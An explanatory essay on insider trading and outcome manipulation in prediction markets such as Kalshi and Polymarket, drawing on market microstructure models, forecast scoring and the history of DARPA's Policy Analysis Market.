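# Insider trading in prediction markets: when it improves the public forecast and when it distorts the event

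## How a betting price becomes a public forecast

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on future events. Insider trading in these markets is trading by people who have relevant non-public information through a job, an office or a relationship. The two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, list contracts on elections, inflation, sport, the weather and the price of Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that their combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

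Many people who never place a bet use prediction market prices. Journalists and policymakers quote a contract at 30 cents as a 30% chance. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) treats that information as the main product of a prediction market, whereas a stock market also directs capital to companies. If this is right, an insider who trades on a secret serves the public, because her trades make the price more accurate. But some insiders can also cause or prevent the event, and a contract then gives them a financial reason to change the outcome that readers of the price want to foresee.

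### One contract, from order to settlement

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes one that Kalshi offered on May 7, 2025, six days before the US consumer price index for April came out. The question was whether prices had risen by more than 0.3% over the month. Traders could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents.

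Suppose someone buys Yes at 32 cents. Kalshi takes no side in the bet, so the trader who posted the offer puts up the other 68 cents and holds No. The dollar is held until settlement, when a named source and method determine what the contract pays. If the official figure is above 0.3%, the buyer collects the dollar and gains 68 cents. If it is 0.3% or lower, the other trader collects the dollar and the buyer loses her 32 cents. Either of them can sell earlier at the current market price. Ignoring fees, the buyer breaks even on average if the event has a 32% chance, which is why people read the price as an implied probability.

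The prices come from an order book, the list of standing offers. On Kalshi, a trader who posts an offer is a "maker" and one who accepts it is a "taker". No cost 72 cents because a maker had bid 28 cents for Yes, and the two stakes together make up the $1 payout. To trade immediately, a taker pays the spread, which was the four-cent gap between that bid and the 32-cent asking price. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was available at 32 cents, with another $3,336 at 33. A trader who felt sure that inflation had jumped would accept those offers and then more expensive ones, raising the price. Her trades would bring her information into the price, but a trader with no information could move it the same way.

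Kalshi's page showed 28% because it displays the price of the last trade. A journalist could have defended reporting the chance as 28%, 32% or the midpoint, 30%.

Most busy contracts also have a market maker, a trader or program that always offers to buy and sell. On Kalshi, firms such as Susquehanna do this. A market maker earns the spread from ordinary customers and loses money to customers who know more than it does, which economists call adverse selection. On a question that attracts few traders, a sponsor can provide a counterparty by using a market scoring rule, an automated market maker that Hanson (2007) set out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and receives the new probability's score minus the score the old one would have earned. The sponsor's loss depends only on the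 first and last probabilities, so it has a limit. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the logarithmic version with a scale of $100 limits the loss to about $69, however many people trade.

### Grading a forecast

A single forecast of 30% is hard to fault because it allows for either outcome, but forecasts can be scored over many events. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a measure for weather forecasters that is now standard. In its usual form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

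The score mixes several qualities, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated in 1973. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − informativeness + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged across groups and weighted by their size. Informativeness is the squared gap between that share and o, the share of all events that happened, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians call it "resolution", but traders use that word for settlement. Base uncertainty is o(1 − o), which depends only on the events and peaks at 0.25 when half of them happen.

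Take ten events of which three happen, so that base uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and four people who forecast them:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Informativeness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate judge | 30% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Analyst | 60% for five events, three of which happen; 0% for the other five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Timid analyst | 40% and 20% for the same two groups | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
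| Fully informed insider | 100% for the three that happen; 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The base-rate judge described in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* gives every event the same probability. She is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 30% of the events to which she gave 30% happened, but her forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. The timid analyst is badly calibrated, yet he scores better than she does because he separates the events that are more likely to happen from those that are less likely.

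His fault is also easier to correct. A reader who has followed him for a while can learn that events he gives a 40% chance happen 60% of the time, and that events he gives 20% never happen. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that past results can always be used to correct calibration statistically, but that such a correction can't make a forecast more informative. That requires someone who knows more about the individual events, as an insider does.

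### How accurate the markets already are

Bürgi and colleagues collected 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025. Each contract had stayed open for at least a day and drawn at least $1,000 in trades. They recorded the last price on the closing day and at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days before it. Counting the Yes and No sides separately, they had 313,972 prices. The often-quoted figure of more than 300,000 contracts comes from this count of prices.

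The prices predicted outcomes well. Higher-priced contracts won more often, roughly in line with their price, and the average error shrank day by day as closing approached, with a steep drop on the last day. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about two-thirds of the prices were either at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, where traders already regarded the question as nearly settled.

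The remaining errors followed a pattern known from racetrack betting as the favorite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are priced too high and likely ones slightly too low. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers above 50 cents made a small profit. A large percentage loss can come from a small forecasting error. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average, but the price overstates the probability by only two percentage points. That error should matter less to a newspaper reader than to a gambler, unless the forecast concerns a rare catastrophe.

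Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and their average belief is 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so they judge a 5% chance to be about 9% on average. When the contracts were sorted into fifths by trading volume, the bias appeared in every fifth, including the most traded. It was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

On Polymarket the bias is less certain. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, but with a margin of error that includes zero. When each contract had equal weight, the loss was 6.3 cents per dollar. When contracts on the same event, such as those on each candidate in one election, were first pooled and the events weighted equally, buyers of longshots gained 4.1 cents per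 dollar. The usual pattern was absent in sports.

The probability a price implies depends as much on the market's subject as on the price level. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges; on Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the end had about an 83% chance of paying out. Weather prices in the last two days were too extreme. Le estimates that events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in Kalshi's political markets and 69% of the time in its weather markets. In Kalshi's political markets, the largest trades went with the prices that were most compressed toward 50%, although big trades might be expected to come from informed people and make prices more accurate. Le did not find that link reliably on Polymarket and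 offers no cause for it.

These are all faults of calibration, and a careful reader could adjust for them. A harder test is whether the markets provide information that other forecasts do not. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) runs that test on economic contracts. It first turns sets of contracts into full distributions. For example, if "above 4.00%" trades at 40 cents and "above 4.25%" at 22, the 18-cent difference implies an 18% chance that the Federal Reserve's interest rate lands in between. It then compares Kalshi's forecasts on the day of each release with the consensus of economists polled by Bloomberg. For headline inflation, the median of Kalshi's distribution missed by 0.063 percentage points on average, against 0.081 for the economists. For core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) and unemployment, the two were about equally accurate.

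Kalshi's most likely interest rate outcome on the day before each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022 was correct every time. Futures prices were wrong once, in September 2024, when Kalshi traders leaned toward the half-point cut that followed over a quarter-point cut. One meeting is thin evidence that Kalshi forecasts better, but the overall record is decent evidence that a market open to the general public can keep up with professionals.

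Diercks and colleagues also checked calibration by looking at where each published figure fell within the distribution implied by Kalshi's prices. In a calibrated market, the figures fall evenly across the percentiles of that distribution. They nearly did, although inflation and unemployment came in low slightly more often than the prices implied, and the researchers judge the prices "fairly well calibrated".

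The prices in all of these studies already include whatever insiders contributed to them. They are a baseline for markets as they now run, and nobody can tell from them how a market without insiders would have performed.

### Why the price need not be anyone's probability

Even a well-calibrated price need not match any trader's belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) shows this with a simple model. Traders disagree about the chance of an event, each has a fixed budget unrelated to their opinion, and each spends all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced. Suppose the price of Yes is 75 cents, and let s be the share of the money held by traders who put the chance above 75%. Each of their dollars buys 1/0.75 Yes contracts, and each dollar on the other side buys 1/0.25 No contracts. The numbers of Yes and No contracts must be equal, so s/0.75 =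 (1 − s)/0.25, which gives s = 0.75. We can infer from the price that three-quarters of the traders think the chance is higher than 75%, but not how much higher, or how low the others' estimates are.

At a price of 75 cents, the average belief can therefore lie almost anywhere between about 56% and 94%. It is near 56% (0.75 × 0.75) if the optimists are barely above 75% and the pessimists are at zero, and near 94% if the optimists are certain and the pessimists are only just below 75%. In general, at a price p the average lies between p² and 2p − p². Manski's own example was a contract on the fall of Saddam Hussein, which stood at 75 cents in October 2002. Without the simplifying assumptions, the price is an even less reliable guide to the average belief. It gives more weight to rich traders' views when they differ from poor traders' views, and cautious traders stake less than their opinions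 would warrant.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that in a broad class of models, the price usually stays near the average belief when traders are plausibly cautious and disagree to a plausible degree. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), objected more bluntly that defenders of these markets had promised a good prediction, not a report of the average belief. That seems right as far as it goes, and the calibration studies test whether prices predict well. Insiders strengthen the objection, because when one trader knows the answer and a thousand are guessing, the average belief is a poor forecast and a good price has moved away from it.

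### Knowing, deciding, altering the record, pushing the price

A trader can have advantages other than already having seen the answer. Suppose a contract covers whether a company will release a new phone by June 30, and Yes trades at 40 cents. The exchange will settle the contract using the release date on the company's website.

An assistant at the company has read an internal memo saying the phone will be late. He buys No until Yes falls to 10 cents. He *knows the outcome*, and his trades don't affect when the phone comes out. This is the plain form of insider trading, which is one kind of informed trading. Another kind is trading by an outside analyst who reaches the same conclusion by counting shipments of parts.

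Now suppose the phone is on schedule, and the head of the product division buys No and then orders a delay. She is a *decider*, a person who can bring about, prevent or materially influence the event, and she has committed outcome manipulation. The Brier score does not distinguish her from the assistant, because in both cases the price fell from 40 cents to 10 and the phone did not appear, so the squared error dropped from 0.16 to 0.01. By this usual measure she improved the forecast, even though the phone was going to be on time until she traded.

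The employee who runs the website can instead buy Yes and post a June release date for a phone that will reach the shops in July. The contract then pays as if the phone were on time, because he has *altered the settlement source*. Dai and colleagues study a version of this settlement manipulation that needs no access to any company. Polymarket lists a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Until August 2026, it settled the contract on a single reading from a feed that averages prices on the major exchanges. A trader who held Yes could buy Bitcoin in the last seconds to try to push that reading above the starting price.

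Finally, a shareholder who wants newspapers to report that the phone is on its way might buy Yes at 40, 50 and 60 cents. She has no information and no influence over the phone or the website, so she *only pushes the price*. This is price manipulation, and it gives every trader who knows better a reason to sell to her. Dai and colleagues cite earlier field research that found the effects of such attempts soon reversed.

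Whether someone is an insider depends on their access to information, not on which of these types they belong to. The shareholder is not an insider, and neither is the spectator who bets that a match will be interrupted and then runs onto the field, though he is a decider. Influence also varies in degree. A member of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has one of twelve votes, so she can affect the result but not dictate it, and she has a better idea than the public of how her colleagues will vote.

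One person can combine all of this. The head of the product division knows the schedule, can change it, may be able to tell the web team what to post, and has enough money to move a thin market for an afternoon. Someone who sees only her purchase of No cannot tell whether she knows of a delay or plans to cause one. She may buy before she has decided. Once she decides, she knows the outcome because she chose it, so any trader with real control over the outcome also has inside knowledge at that point. The assistant with the memo has inside knowledge but cannot control the outcome.

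## Theory: how an insider's trades carry information to the public

The case for letting insiders trade began with company shares. In 1966 the American law professor Henry Manne defended the practice in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. Bullard (2016) summarizes his argument in *Insider Trading in a Mannean Marketplace*: when insiders are allowed to profit from secret information, share prices reflect it sooner, and capital then moves sooner to the companies that can use it best.

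Manne also doubted that insiders harm the people they trade with. Macey and Enriques cite him and point out that most of those people would have traded anyway, because they needed cash or wanted to rebalance their savings. When an insider sells ahead of bad news, her sales lower the price, so anyone who was already going to buy that day pays less.

Manne later extended the idea to prediction markets. Manne (2005), in *Insider Trading*, compared informed share trading with the "virtual" markets that companies and policymakers had started to use, and argued that the share price brings valuable information to top managers in time for them to act on it. In an opinion article the next year, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Should we legalize insider trading?* (2006), he argued that anyone who believes in the wisdom of crowds should stop excluding the best-informed members of the crowd. He would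 still have excluded anyone whose contract or other legal duty forbade trading, and he regarded government officials as "another story", according to a further extract in Truth on the Market's *Henry Manne on Behavioral Finance & Insider Trading* (2006). These exceptions are broad, since many insiders have a legal duty not to trade.

Hanson's *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) begins with companies that were trying out internal markets, in which employees bet on sales or completion dates. Managers gave insider trading law as one reason for not running these markets on the most valuable questions, such as whether to merge or replace the chief executive. The prices would give every participating employee information that could move the company's shares, which would make the whole staff insiders. Hanson preferred to let each company decide who could trade its shares, but he thought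 this was politically infeasible.

By 2026 he was blunter about insiders on public betting exchanges, telling Fortune, "You want them trading" (Roytburg, 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*). He argued that these markets exist to inform decisions, and decisions need the most accurate prices available.

Both men assume that the public will learn from an anonymous trader's purchase, even though nobody else can see the reasons for it. In the 1980s, economists worked out how this can happen.

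### When one trader in five knows the answer

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market maker in company shares. The model applies easily to an event contract. Traders arrive anonymously, one at a time, and buy or sell at the market maker's posted prices. Some of them know what the contract will pay, and the rest trade for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Competition from other market makers keeps his expected profit on each trade at zero. Nobody in the model can influence the event.

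Suppose the event has a 20% chance of happening and one trader in five knows whether it will. She buys Yes if it will happen and sells Yes if it won't. (On a real exchange, she could buy No instead of selling Yes.) The other four buy or sell at random. Now take 1,000 such contracts and let one trader arrive at each:

| First trader to arrive | Event will happen (200 contracts) | Event will not happen (800 contracts) |
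|---|---|---|
| Insider buys Yes | 40 | 0 |
| Insider sells Yes | 0 | 160 |
| Uninformed trader buys Yes | 80 | 320 |
| Uninformed trader sells Yes | 80 | 320 |

The event happens in 120 of the 440 cases where a trader buys (27%) and 80 of the 560 where a trader sells (14%). The market maker therefore breaks even by selling Yes at about 27 cents and buying it at about 14. Across the 1,000 contracts, he loses about $52 to the 200 insiders and gains the same amount from the 800 uninformed traders, who lose an average of 6.5 cents each.

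Those losses weaken the claim that insiders leave other traders unharmed. Since the market maker breaks even, uninformed traders as a group pay the insiders' entire profit through the spread, although a particular buyer may get a better price because an insider sold before her.

The market maker learns from each trade. A purchase has a 60% chance if the event will happen and a 40% chance if it won't, so each purchase multiplies the odds of the event by 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. The odds start at 0.25, which is 20% divided by 80%. After n more purchases than sales:

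odds = 0.25 × 1.5ⁿ

Ten net purchases raise the odds to 14.4, a probability of about 94%. The random traders buy about as often as they sell, so only the insiders push the price steadily in one direction. If the event is going to happen, reaching ten net purchases takes about 50 trades on average. By then a newspaper reader can see from the price that the event is very likely, although nobody has identified an insider or heard what she knows.

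If only one trader in ten were an insider, the opening spread would be about 6 cents instead of 13, but the price would take about 200 trades to rise as far. Glosten and Milgrom found that this trade-off holds generally when insiders are few. Doubling their share roughly doubles the spread and cuts the time the price takes to reflect their information to about a quarter.

### More informative, but no better calibrated

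Defenders of insider trading usually say that it makes prices more accurate. In the model, it makes prices more informative but leaves their calibration unchanged. Each transaction price equals the probability of the event given all the trades so far, so events that trade at 27% happen 27% of the time whatever the share of insiders. Without insiders, the price would stay at 20% for every event, and the market would be calibrated but uninformative, like the base-rate judge.

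Insiders make the forecast more informative. In the example, its expected Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.156 after one trade and to about 0.04 after 50. Calibration error is zero throughout, so the whole improvement comes from separating the events that will happen from those that won't.

Insiders can improve calibration only if something else has already biased prices. Where longshots are overpriced, as on Kalshi, insiders who know that a particular longshot will fail can sell it and bring the average longshot price closer to the rate at which longshots win. But an outsider with a record of past results could make the same correction by selling longshots as a group.

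The model's perfect calibration also depends on the strong assumption that the market maker knows how common insiders are. Suppose he believes that one trader in ten is an insider when the real figure is one in five. He then multiplies the odds by only 1.22 after each purchase, and ten net purchases take the price to 65% when the event's true chance is 94%. A market with more insiders than the market maker expects would therefore have prices too close to 50%. This might help explain the pattern Le found in Kalshi's political contracts, though other explanations are possible.

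A market maker can also distort the price by overestimating the share of insiders. If it believes that one trader in five is an insider when none are, a chance excess of ten purchases over sales will raise the price to 94%, even though the probability is still 20%. A widely reported scandal could therefore worsen calibration if it led market makers to mistake ordinary orders for insider trades.

### Why an insider takes her time

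In Glosten and Milgrom's example, an insider buys or sells a single contract when her turn comes. In Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), she chooses how much to trade and when. She is the only insider and knows what the asset will be worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell at random. The market makers see only the total of everyone's orders, and they set the price at the asset's expected value given that total.

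A very large order would give the insider away, and the price would jump before she could profit much. She profits more by splitting her trades into small orders that the market makers can't tell apart from noise. If there is only one round of trading, she holds back enough that the price absorbs half of her information, meaning that the variance of the market makers' estimate falls by half. If trading is continuous, the price absorbs her information at a steady rate and reaches the true value only at the end. Her expected profit with continuous trading is twice what she could make in a single round.

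Someone who checks the price halfway through trading therefore learns half of what the insider knew at the start. The rate should not be exactly steady in a prediction market, because an event contract pays either zero or a dollar, while Kyle's asset can take any value. The insider should still have a motive to delay. In Kyle's model, if uninformed betting doubles, the insider doubles her orders and her profit, and the price remains just as informative throughout.

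Kyle's model assumes a single insider. If 40 people at the phone company had received the memo about the late launch, each would have had a reason to trade before the others, and the price would probably have moved within hours. Information is therefore likely to reach the public most slowly when only one person has it.

An insider profits from the public's ignorance while it lasts, which is a problem for the defense of insider trading. An official who could announce a decision on Monday might spend the week buying contracts instead. Macey and Enriques describe the same worry about company managers, whom the law professor Stephen Bainbridge expects to delay disclosure when they can trade on the news. The public is worse off if the insider would otherwise have published the information at once. But if it would have stayed secret until a scheduled announcement, even a slow leak through the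 price gives people some of it early.

Hanson's partial answer, which he gave to Roytburg, is that organizations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but the law goes too far when it obliges everyone who has promised secrecy to keep the promise. He compares trading with journalism, and suggests that any law barring government employees from prediction markets should, by the same logic, bar them from talking to reporters. The comparison works well for the organization, which loses its secret either way, but less well for the public. Someone who gives a reporter the whole story usually has no reason to spread it over several weeks, while Kyle's insider makes more money by doing so.

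In 2007, Hanson discussed a stronger remedy, which would require a well-informed trader to announce each specific trade, perhaps an hour before making it, if she wanted to deal with less informed people. She could no longer hide her trading, and others could adjust their prices before losing money to her. But if the announcement moved the price all the way to the correct value, she would earn nothing by trading and would have no financial reason to announce the trade.

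### Who pays for the information

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the general form of this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already contained all available information, nobody could profit by finding out more. Nobody would pay for research, and the information would not get into prices. A market therefore has to leave informed traders some profit. In a prediction market, where every dollar won is a dollar someone else lost, that profit has to come from people who know less. Macey and Enriques accept this and call uninformed bets the subsidy that pays for accuracy.

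Unlike a researcher, an insider has no research costs to recover, because she learned the secret through her job. But she still needs someone to trade with. Glosten and Milgrom note that if everyone were rational and traded only for profit, the spread would be so wide that nobody would trade. Their market works because some people have other reasons to trade. Someone might sell shares to raise cash, whereas in a prediction market the other reason is mostly that people enjoy betting.

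Bainbridge raised this objection to insiders in prediction markets in 2005. He agreed that they would improve forecasts, probably by more than in the stock market, because they would make up a larger share of traders. But he asked who would bet against a person who could not lose. Farrell (2005) added in *Even breaks* that if these markets need people who bet for fun, they will work for sport but work badly for many important questions of public policy, which few people enjoy betting on.

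The worked example leaves out this danger because its uninformed traders buy and sell at random whatever the price. Glosten and Milgrom also considered traders who drop out as prices get worse. Suppose half of the uninformed arrivals would buy Yes at the fair price of 20 cents, fewer would buy as the price rose, and none would buy at 40. Once insiders make up more than about 15% of arrivals, no selling price covers the market maker's losses to them. He stops selling Yes, and insiders who know that the event will happen can no longer trade on that knowledge.

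Under other assumptions the market maker stops buying as well. The market then stays closed until the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way, because without trades he has nothing to learn from. Too many insiders can therefore keep inside information out of the price.

James Surowiecki, who wrote *The Wisdom of Crowds*, replied in the comments under Farrell's post that people are bad at judging how much they know. Overconfident bettors therefore keep coming, which hurts them but helps the forecast. The $24 billion traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026 suggests he was right about popular questions, but it is weaker evidence about the dull ones that worried Farrell.

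Hanson tells his students that a poker player who can't spot the fool at the table should leave, because he is the fool. This is sound advice for each player, but if everyone followed it, insiders would have no one left to win money from.

A sponsor can pay insiders for their information. Hanson argued in 2007 that a prediction market can be informative with very little trading, as long as a few people who know something have a reason to take part. His market scoring rule can give them one. Suppose the sponsor uses the logarithmic version with a scale of $100 and opens the question at 20%. An insider who knows that the event will happen can raise the probability to almost 100% and earn nearly $161. If she knows that it won't happen, she can lower the probability to almost zero and earn about $22. If the opening 20% was right, the sponsor pays about $50 on average, and no uninformed bettor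 has to lose anything. The insider also has a reason to trade quickly, because another informed trader could claim the reward first.

The sponsor has to want the answer enough to pay for it, and few people will risk their jobs for $161. A larger scale would raise both the reward and the sponsor's cost. Still, the sponsor's payment removes the theoretical objection that insiders can only inform the public at the expense of gamblers. Glosten and Milgrom reached a related conclusion for shares. In their example, everyone could gain if the market maker were free to lose money on some trades and recover it on others.

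Macey and Enriques, by contrast, argue that wide spreads matter less in prediction markets than in the stock market. Wide spreads in stocks raise costs for people saving for retirement and make it more expensive for companies to raise capital. Event contracts don't finance companies, so a gambler who stays away because the other traders are too well informed loses only some entertainment. Exchanges also earn fees on trades, so they have a reason to restrict insiders if customers start to leave.

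This is persuasive about savings and investment, but it fits poorly with the rest of their argument. If adverse selection drives away the bettors whose losses pay for accurate prices, the forecast, which they regard as the market's main product, becomes less accurate. Even before anyone leaves, a 13-cent spread makes the forecast harder to read.

### When insiders discourage other people's research

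Fishman and Hagerty (1992) showed in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices* that insider trading can make share prices less efficient. Other traders do less research and trade less when they expect to face an insider, and information becomes concentrated in one trader. Both effects weaken competition. Weaker competition may make prices less efficient because, in Kyle's model, an informed trader without competitors can release her information slowly.

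Suppose the analyst who predicts the phone's launch date by counting shipments of parts has to spend $500 on his research. He would earn $800 from trading if he were the best-informed person in the market. If employees usually trade before he does, he might expect to earn only $300, which is less than the research costs, so he gives it up.

When an employee with the memo trades, the public loses little, because the memo is better evidence than the shipments. The public loses more when no employee trades, perhaps because they all respect their contracts or because nobody has written the memo yet, since the price then reflects neither the memo nor the shipments. A ban that insiders sometimes break could be especially bad for the forecast, because it might deter analysts without reliably bringing in anyone who knows more.

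The same loss can occur when an insider knows only part of the answer. A member of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee knows how she intends to vote, but outside researchers may better understand the economic data that will sway the other eleven members. If her trading discouraged their research, the market could lose more information than it gained about her vote.

Insiders are therefore most useful when someone already knows the complete answer but the public doesn't. Two days before an inflation report comes out, a statistician who has seen the figure knows more than any outside research could reveal. Six months earlier, no insider knows the figure because it depends on prices that thousands of businesses have yet to set, so the forecast relies on people who are willing to do the research.

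## Theory: what happens when a trader can bring the event about

In the models of Glosten and Milgrom and of Kyle, an insider can learn the outcome but can't change it. If she can change it, the market rewards her for causing the event as well as for informing the public. US senators raised this objection to a government research project in 2003, and the government cancelled it within a day.

### The Policy Analysis Market

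The project was the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded to find out whether betting could improve forecasts of unrest in the Middle East. Hanson, one of the designers, tells its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight countries each quarter, and totals such as US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. The team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidize trading, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

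A sample screen on the project's website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a missile attack from North Korea. Senator Ron Wyden's press release, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, also mentioned the overthrow of the king of Jordan and pointed out that people who had bet on such events would have profited from them.

On July 28, 2003, two senators complained that the Pentagon was planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. The next day Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, said the program "could provide an incentive, actually, to commit acts of terrorism", according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. He believed that even terrorists would be allowed to bet. The defense secretary had canceled the program that morning. The Washington Times (2003) quoted Hillary Clinton, then a senator, calling it "a futures market in death". On July 31, in the Los Angeles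 Times article *Terrorism*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz (2003) acknowledged that information about a possible attack is valuable, but said the plan took the government's "naive belief in free-market economics" to a new level of absurdity.

The senators' accusation had some basis, because the organizers had put an assassination on their sample screen and planned to include casualties of terrorism as a topic. Hanson calls the accusation false, and he is right that the main questions concerned whole countries and that the stakes were tiny. But he later defended something closer to what the senators feared. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005) reports his argument that markets might help to predict the methods and targets of attacks, though they would be more useful for predicting how security budgets affect the harm from terrorism.

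Hanson gave a fuller answer to the charge of sabotage in 2006. He argued that people who want to profit from harm can already use the stock market, and he knew of nobody who had succeeded. A thorough study of the September 11, 2001 attacks found no suspicious trading, and nobody has linked any trades to the 1982 Tylenol poisonings. The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the share price fell, then set off malicious code in a thousand of the company's computers. He did $3 million of damage, but the share price did not fall and investigators soon caught him.

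Hanson's explanation was that skilled saboteurs and people with money to invest have trouble finding each other in secret. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so a single act of sabotage is an unreliable way to make money. But people do commit murder for life insurance, because a single death triggers the payment.

An event contract resembles life insurance more than a share, since it pays out based on the event itself, however investors react. Hanson accepted that sabotage could be a problem in markets on small matters, such as a project that many employees could delay, and suggested remedies such as capping bets by people who could influence the outcome. He also took comfort in how little money prediction markets handled, which was reasonable in 2006 but is much less so at today's trading volumes.

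*Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism* quotes an interview in which the economist Kip Viscusi objected that bettors can affect the probability of an attack and might launch one to collect their winnings. The post complains that he had not looked at the evidence. A reader commenting at Econlib (2007) thought the debate had confused two problems. He wrote that the worry was that the market would gain its accuracy by making attacks more likely, and that nobody was saying terrorists' bets would make it less accurate. He also doubted that terrorists would want to bet, because it could draw the authorities' attention.

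### What a decider stands to gain

Suppose a decider buys q contracts at price p and then causes the event at a cost of c. Each contract pays $1, so:

profit = q(1 − p) − c

The cost, c, includes her effort, the risk of punishment and anything else she loses if the event happens, such as a bonus for finishing a project on time. If she can't guarantee the event but can raise its probability from p to s, her expected profit on q contracts is q(s − p) − c. A committee member who can raise the chance of an interest rate cut from 20% to 35% gains an average of 15 cents per contract before subtracting c.

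Unlikely events offer the largest gains:

| Price of Yes | Gain per contract | Gain on $1,000 staked at that price | Limit under a logarithmic scoring rule with b = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 95 cents | $19,000 | $2,996 |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | $1,000 | $693 |
| 95 cents | 5 cents | $53 | $51 |

She would make the $19,000 only if she could buy 20,000 contracts without raising the price, which would require other traders to put up $19,000 against her. On a question with little trading, they might put up only a few hundred dollars at 5 cents.

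Terrorism was therefore a poor example of the danger in the Policy Analysis Market. An attack is expensive and risky, and winnings of a few tens or hundreds of dollars would add almost nothing to a terrorist's motives. The temptation is greater when one person can cause an unlikely event with almost no expense or risk, for instance by using a particular word in a speech.

A trader can acquire an incentive to bring the event about after she has placed her bet. Suppose she bought 1,000 contracts at 40 cents in good faith, and the event's chance has since fallen to 10%. If she discovers that she can bring the event about, doing so raises the expected value of her contracts from $100 to $1,000. It is worth doing if it costs her less than $900, whatever she paid for the contracts.

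The limit in the last column comes from the market scoring rule described earlier, in which b is the scale in dollars. A trader who moves the probability from p to r earns b ln(r/p) if the event happens. Since r can't exceed 1, one move can earn her at most b ln(1/p), or about $3,000 when b is $1,000 and p is 5%. Her own purchases raise the price, so the roughly 7,540 contracts needed to move the probability from 5% to 99% cost her $4,554, an average of 60 cents each.

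Conitzer points out in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* that almost all the payments cancel out, so several deciders who take turns can't get more from the sponsor than one could. They can still win more from other traders who push the price back down between the deciders' purchases.

A sponsor could set b low enough that the largest possible gain is smaller than the cost of causing the event. But an insider who only knows that the event will happen earns the same amount as someone who causes it, so setting b that low may give insiders too little reason to trade on what they know. Order books like Kalshi's have no formula that limits gains, so a trader who can decide the event can win as much as other people will stake against her.

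### Accurate prices and extra events

Outcome manipulation need not ruin a market's calibration. Suppose there are 1,000 contracts on different events, each with a 5% chance. Without manipulation, 50 of the events happen. If traders pick 40 of the contracts at random and cause those events, 5% of the other 960 still happen, which is 48. The total is 88, or 8.8%. Two of the 40 would have happened anyway, so the manipulation adds 38 events.

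If nobody expects this, contracts priced at 5% pay out 8.8% of the time. Traders who sell Yes at 5 cents lose an average of 3.8 cents per contract, and in time they should notice and ask for a higher price. At 8.8 cents they break even, and the market is calibrated again. The higher price barely discourages deciders, whose gain falls from 95 cents per contract to 91.2.

| Situation | Events that happen | Prices | Calibration error | Brier score |
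|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deciders | 50 | 5% for all | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Nobody expects deciders | 88 | 5% for all | 0.0014 | 0.0817 |
| Traders know how common deciders are, but not where they will act | 88 | 8.8% for all | 0 | 0.0803 |
| Deciders' trades reveal where they will act | 88 | 100% for 40 contracts, 5% for 960 | 0 | 0.0456 |

A calibrated price of 8.8% still misleads a reader who wants to know how often such events happen when no trader causes them. A factory owner deciding what to spend on fire prevention would see a risk of 8.8%, although the chance of an ordinary fire is 5% and the rest of the risk exists only because people can bet on fires.

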